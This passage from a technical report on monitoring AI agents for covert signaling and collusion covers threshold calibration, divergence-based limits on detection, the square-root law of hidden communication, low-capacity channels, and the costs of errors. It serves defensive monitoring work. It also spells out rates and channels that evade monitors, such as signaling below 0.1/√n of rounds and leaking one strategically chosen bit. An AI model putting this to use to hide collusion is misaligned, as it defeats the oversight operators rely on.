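These thresholds are only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of how innocent agents behave, which usually comes from control runs. Suppose the analyst makes 99 runs with innocent agents and uses the highest score as the threshold. If a new innocent run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any distribution of scores, and even when estimates of mutual information are biased, provided the control runs have the same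 bias.

The 1 percent false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of control runs the analyst might have drawn. With 99 runs, there is about a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 3 percent. With 999 runs and the tenth-highest score as the threshold, there is the same chance that it is above about 1.6 percent. Calibrating the Bonferroni cutoff this way would take about 398,000 control runs, which few operators could carry out.

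Calibration fails when new runs differ from the controls. Suppose a model update raises innocent pairs' scores by one standard deviation, perhaps because the new version chooses suppliers more predictably. A threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would then flag 1.8 percent of innocent pairs, and the 20 false alarms would become about 360.

A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. If the update lowers all scores by one standard deviation, false alarms nearly disappear, but power falls from 80 to about 44 percent. The operator may welcome fewer false alarms without realizing that the test now misses most signaling. Changes in tools or tasks can have the same effect.

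The operator should keep doing control runs and recalibrate after every such change. If the threshold is set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 7 of 200 new control runs exceed it, the calibration is probably out of date, because the chance of 7 or more would be only about 0.4 percent if it were still accurate. Recalibrating on live traffic is risky because any signaling already under way would become part of the baseline.

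### A limit on every test

Even a perfectly calibrated test misses signals that barely change an agent's behavior. Suppose innocent agents accidentally repeat a request in 20 percent of rounds. One agent signals by deliberately repeating a request in 10 percent of rounds, and the monitor cannot predict which ones. Accidental repeats still occur in 20 percent of the remaining rounds, so the overall share rises to 28 percent.

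The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two distributions are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of an observation x if the agent is innocent, and q(x) is its probability if the agent is signaling. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For one round of the example:

D = 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.28) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.72) ≈ −0.067 + 0.084 = 0.017

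The growth of 0.020 per round in the sequential test was also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses the divergence to bound how well any test can perform. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a real signal.

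1. A test raises an alarm for some possible records and not for others. The chance of an alarm is α if the agent is innocent and 1 − β if it is signaling.
2. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of records. The records that trigger an alarm are one such set, so 1 − β − α cannot exceed V. Therefore α + β ≥ 1 − V.
3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that V ≤ √(D/2).
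4. Combining the two gives α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

A test that ignores the data and raises alarms at random has α + β = 1, so the bound limits how much better than guessing any test can be. For one round of the example, α + β must be at least 0.91. The best test raises an alarm on every repeat, which gives α = 0.20 and β = 0.72, for a sum of 0.92.

If rounds are independent, their divergences add up. Ten rounds give D = 0.17, so α + β is at least 0.71. After 100 rounds the minimum falls to 0.08, and once D reaches 2 the bound no longer rules out any error rates.

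*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* gives an example in which the whole record behind a decision has a divergence of 0.005. No test's power can then exceed its false-positive rate by more than 0.05. Among the 19,900 pairs, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.001 would catch an average of at most about 0.26 signaling pairs out of the five, while raising about 20 false alarms. At most about one alarm in 80 would be real.

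### The square-root law

As the record grows, a sender can stay hidden only by signaling less often. Let f be the share of rounds in which the agent makes sure of a repeat. For small f, the divergence per round is about 2f², so halving f cuts it to a quarter. Over n rounds the total is about 2nf², which gives:

α + β ≥ 1 − f√n

To keep α + β at 0.9 or above, the agents can signal in at most a fraction f = 0.1/√n of the n rounds. That is at most 0.1√n rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds they can send 10 times as many signals, and a message 10 times as long.

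| Rounds | Signals that every test has little chance of detecting | Signals if the agent keeps using 0.1 percent of rounds | Excess repeats in the last case, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 |

A simple count of repeats eventually exposes an agent that never slows its signaling. Bash and colleagues prove a similar result for radio signals in random noise. If the message grows faster than the square root of the number of transmissions, either a detector that measures only the signal's power will find it or the receiver cannot read it reliably. A monitor therefore gains a lot from keeping long records, even if its test is crude.

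The law assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret the monitor lacks, that the monitor only observes, and that its observations contain random noise that is independent from round to round. Agents' behavior rarely fits these assumptions neatly. The law also assumes that the monitor knows exactly how innocent behavior is distributed. A real monitor has to estimate this distribution, so it may miss more than the law predicts.

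*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) identifies when the square-root law applies to a broad class of channels. The hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the length of the record if some mixture of signaling actions could look exactly like silence, and otherwise only with the square root of that length.

Network timing is an exception to the square-root law. According to *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016), a sender that adds packets to randomly timed traffic is bound by that law, but information hidden in the delays between existing packets can grow in direct proportion to time. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions channels based on waiting times in queues, where the sender and receiver need enough shared secret data. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that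 models of hidden messages rest on different assumptions about what is realistic. Under some conditions, hidden messages can be perfectly undetectable.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* describes a fixed rate of hidden communication below which detection is no better than chance. Such a rate can exist where perfect hiding is possible. Under the square-root law, however, any constant rate eventually becomes detectable, so the sender's highest safe rate falls as the record grows.

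### When a few bits are enough

The square-root law limits how much agents can say, but a short message may be all they need. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a channel of negligible capacity can still select a harmful outcome. Suppose a program handles someone's financial records and can leak only one bit to another program. A random bit of the file would be almost useless to the receiver. But if both programs understand that the most valuable fact is whether the person is likely to default on a loan, a bit revealing that fact can do much of the damage of leaking the whole file.

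Agents can also coordinate over a very slow channel. Four colluding suppliers need only two bits per auction to choose the winner, so if the auction takes place once a day, a channel that carries two bits a day is enough.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would let a limit on capacity also limit harm:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
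- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The last condition is easy to meet when the harm comes from leaking a large file but hard when it comes from leaking a single fact. A diagnosis that applies to 1 person in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

This conflicts with the older practice of tolerating slow channels. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) recommended a "don't care" policy for channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. At 0.1 bits per second, the four suppliers could choose a winner in 20 seconds.

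Computer security researchers had noticed the weakness long before language-model agents existed. Gligor pointed out in 1993 that a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For such a key, which might stay in use for eight hours, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. For an archive of 10,000 satellite images, he thought a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable, because an hour of continuous leaking would expose less than 0.2 percent of the data.

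Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, described a channel that has zero capacity but still carries short messages without error. The first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. The channel delivers four bits in 15 units of time, but its capacity is zero because capacity is the long-run average rate, which falls toward zero. Moskowitz and Kang proposed judging a channel by message length, transmission time and accuracy as well as capacity. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly separates systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those where the continuous rate matters.

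So the danger of short messages is not new. Senders that choose what to leak are not new either, since a person who writes a malicious program can tell it to look for the most damaging fact. Schroeder de Witt's argument is strongest for agents that choose what to leak while they work, from facts nobody anticipated. There is still limited evidence that agents can do this without prior arrangement. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settle on the same obvious choice in coordination games, but this is easier than agreeing on which private fact would do the most harm.

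Slowing a covert channel is a reasonable way to protect a large archive, but not a decision that depends on one or two bits. In that case, the operator also has to limit what the agents can do with the information, for example by capping the value of contracts they can award without a person's approval. Tests of outcomes, such as whether suppliers take turns winning, may reveal collusion even when the signal is undetectable, but they need to do so before the harm is serious.

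### The cost of mistakes

The sum α + β gives equal weight to the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which makes little sense when innocent pairs outnumber signaling ones by almost 4,000 to 1. A test with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 has a lower sum than the test with α = 0.001 and β = 0.2, but it would raise about 1,990 false alarms instead of 20. Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that signaling and silence are equally likely.

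The analyst can instead compare costs. Suppose catching a signaling pair prevents $20,000 of harm. A false alarm might cost $500 if the response is to rerun the agents' last task under closer observation, or $10,000 if it is to cancel a supplier's contract. The table applies these costs to the four rules for the 19,900 pairs.

| Rule | Average net benefit at $500 per false alarm | Average net benefit at $10,000 per false alarm |
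|---|---|---|
| No correction | $70,000 | −$120,000 |
| False-discovery rate of 50 percent | $60,000 | $31,000 |
| False-discovery rate of 10 percent | $38,000 | $36,000 |
| Bonferroni | $26,000 | $25,500 |

The loosest rule goes from best to worst as the burden of responding to an alarm grows. An operator can therefore use two thresholds, a low one for extra logging or an experiment and a much higher one for suspending an agent or accusing its owner. The higher one should also require evidence from an experiment, since a small p-value alone cannot rule out a common cause.

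Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Investigating a flagged pair can often show that it is innocent, but nobody investigates a signaling pair the test never flagged. Staff who deal only with false alarms may keep raising the threshold without realizing how many signaling pairs they now miss. Gligor also warns that false detections can make it impossible to tell harmless activity from real use of a channel.

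To estimate the miss rate, the operator can add pairs of test agents that exchange harmless signals and count how many pairs the monitor catches. If it catches 40 of 50, its detection rate for those signals is probably between 66 and 90 percent. The rate for real signals may be lower, because the test agents use only the kinds of signal the operator thought to include.
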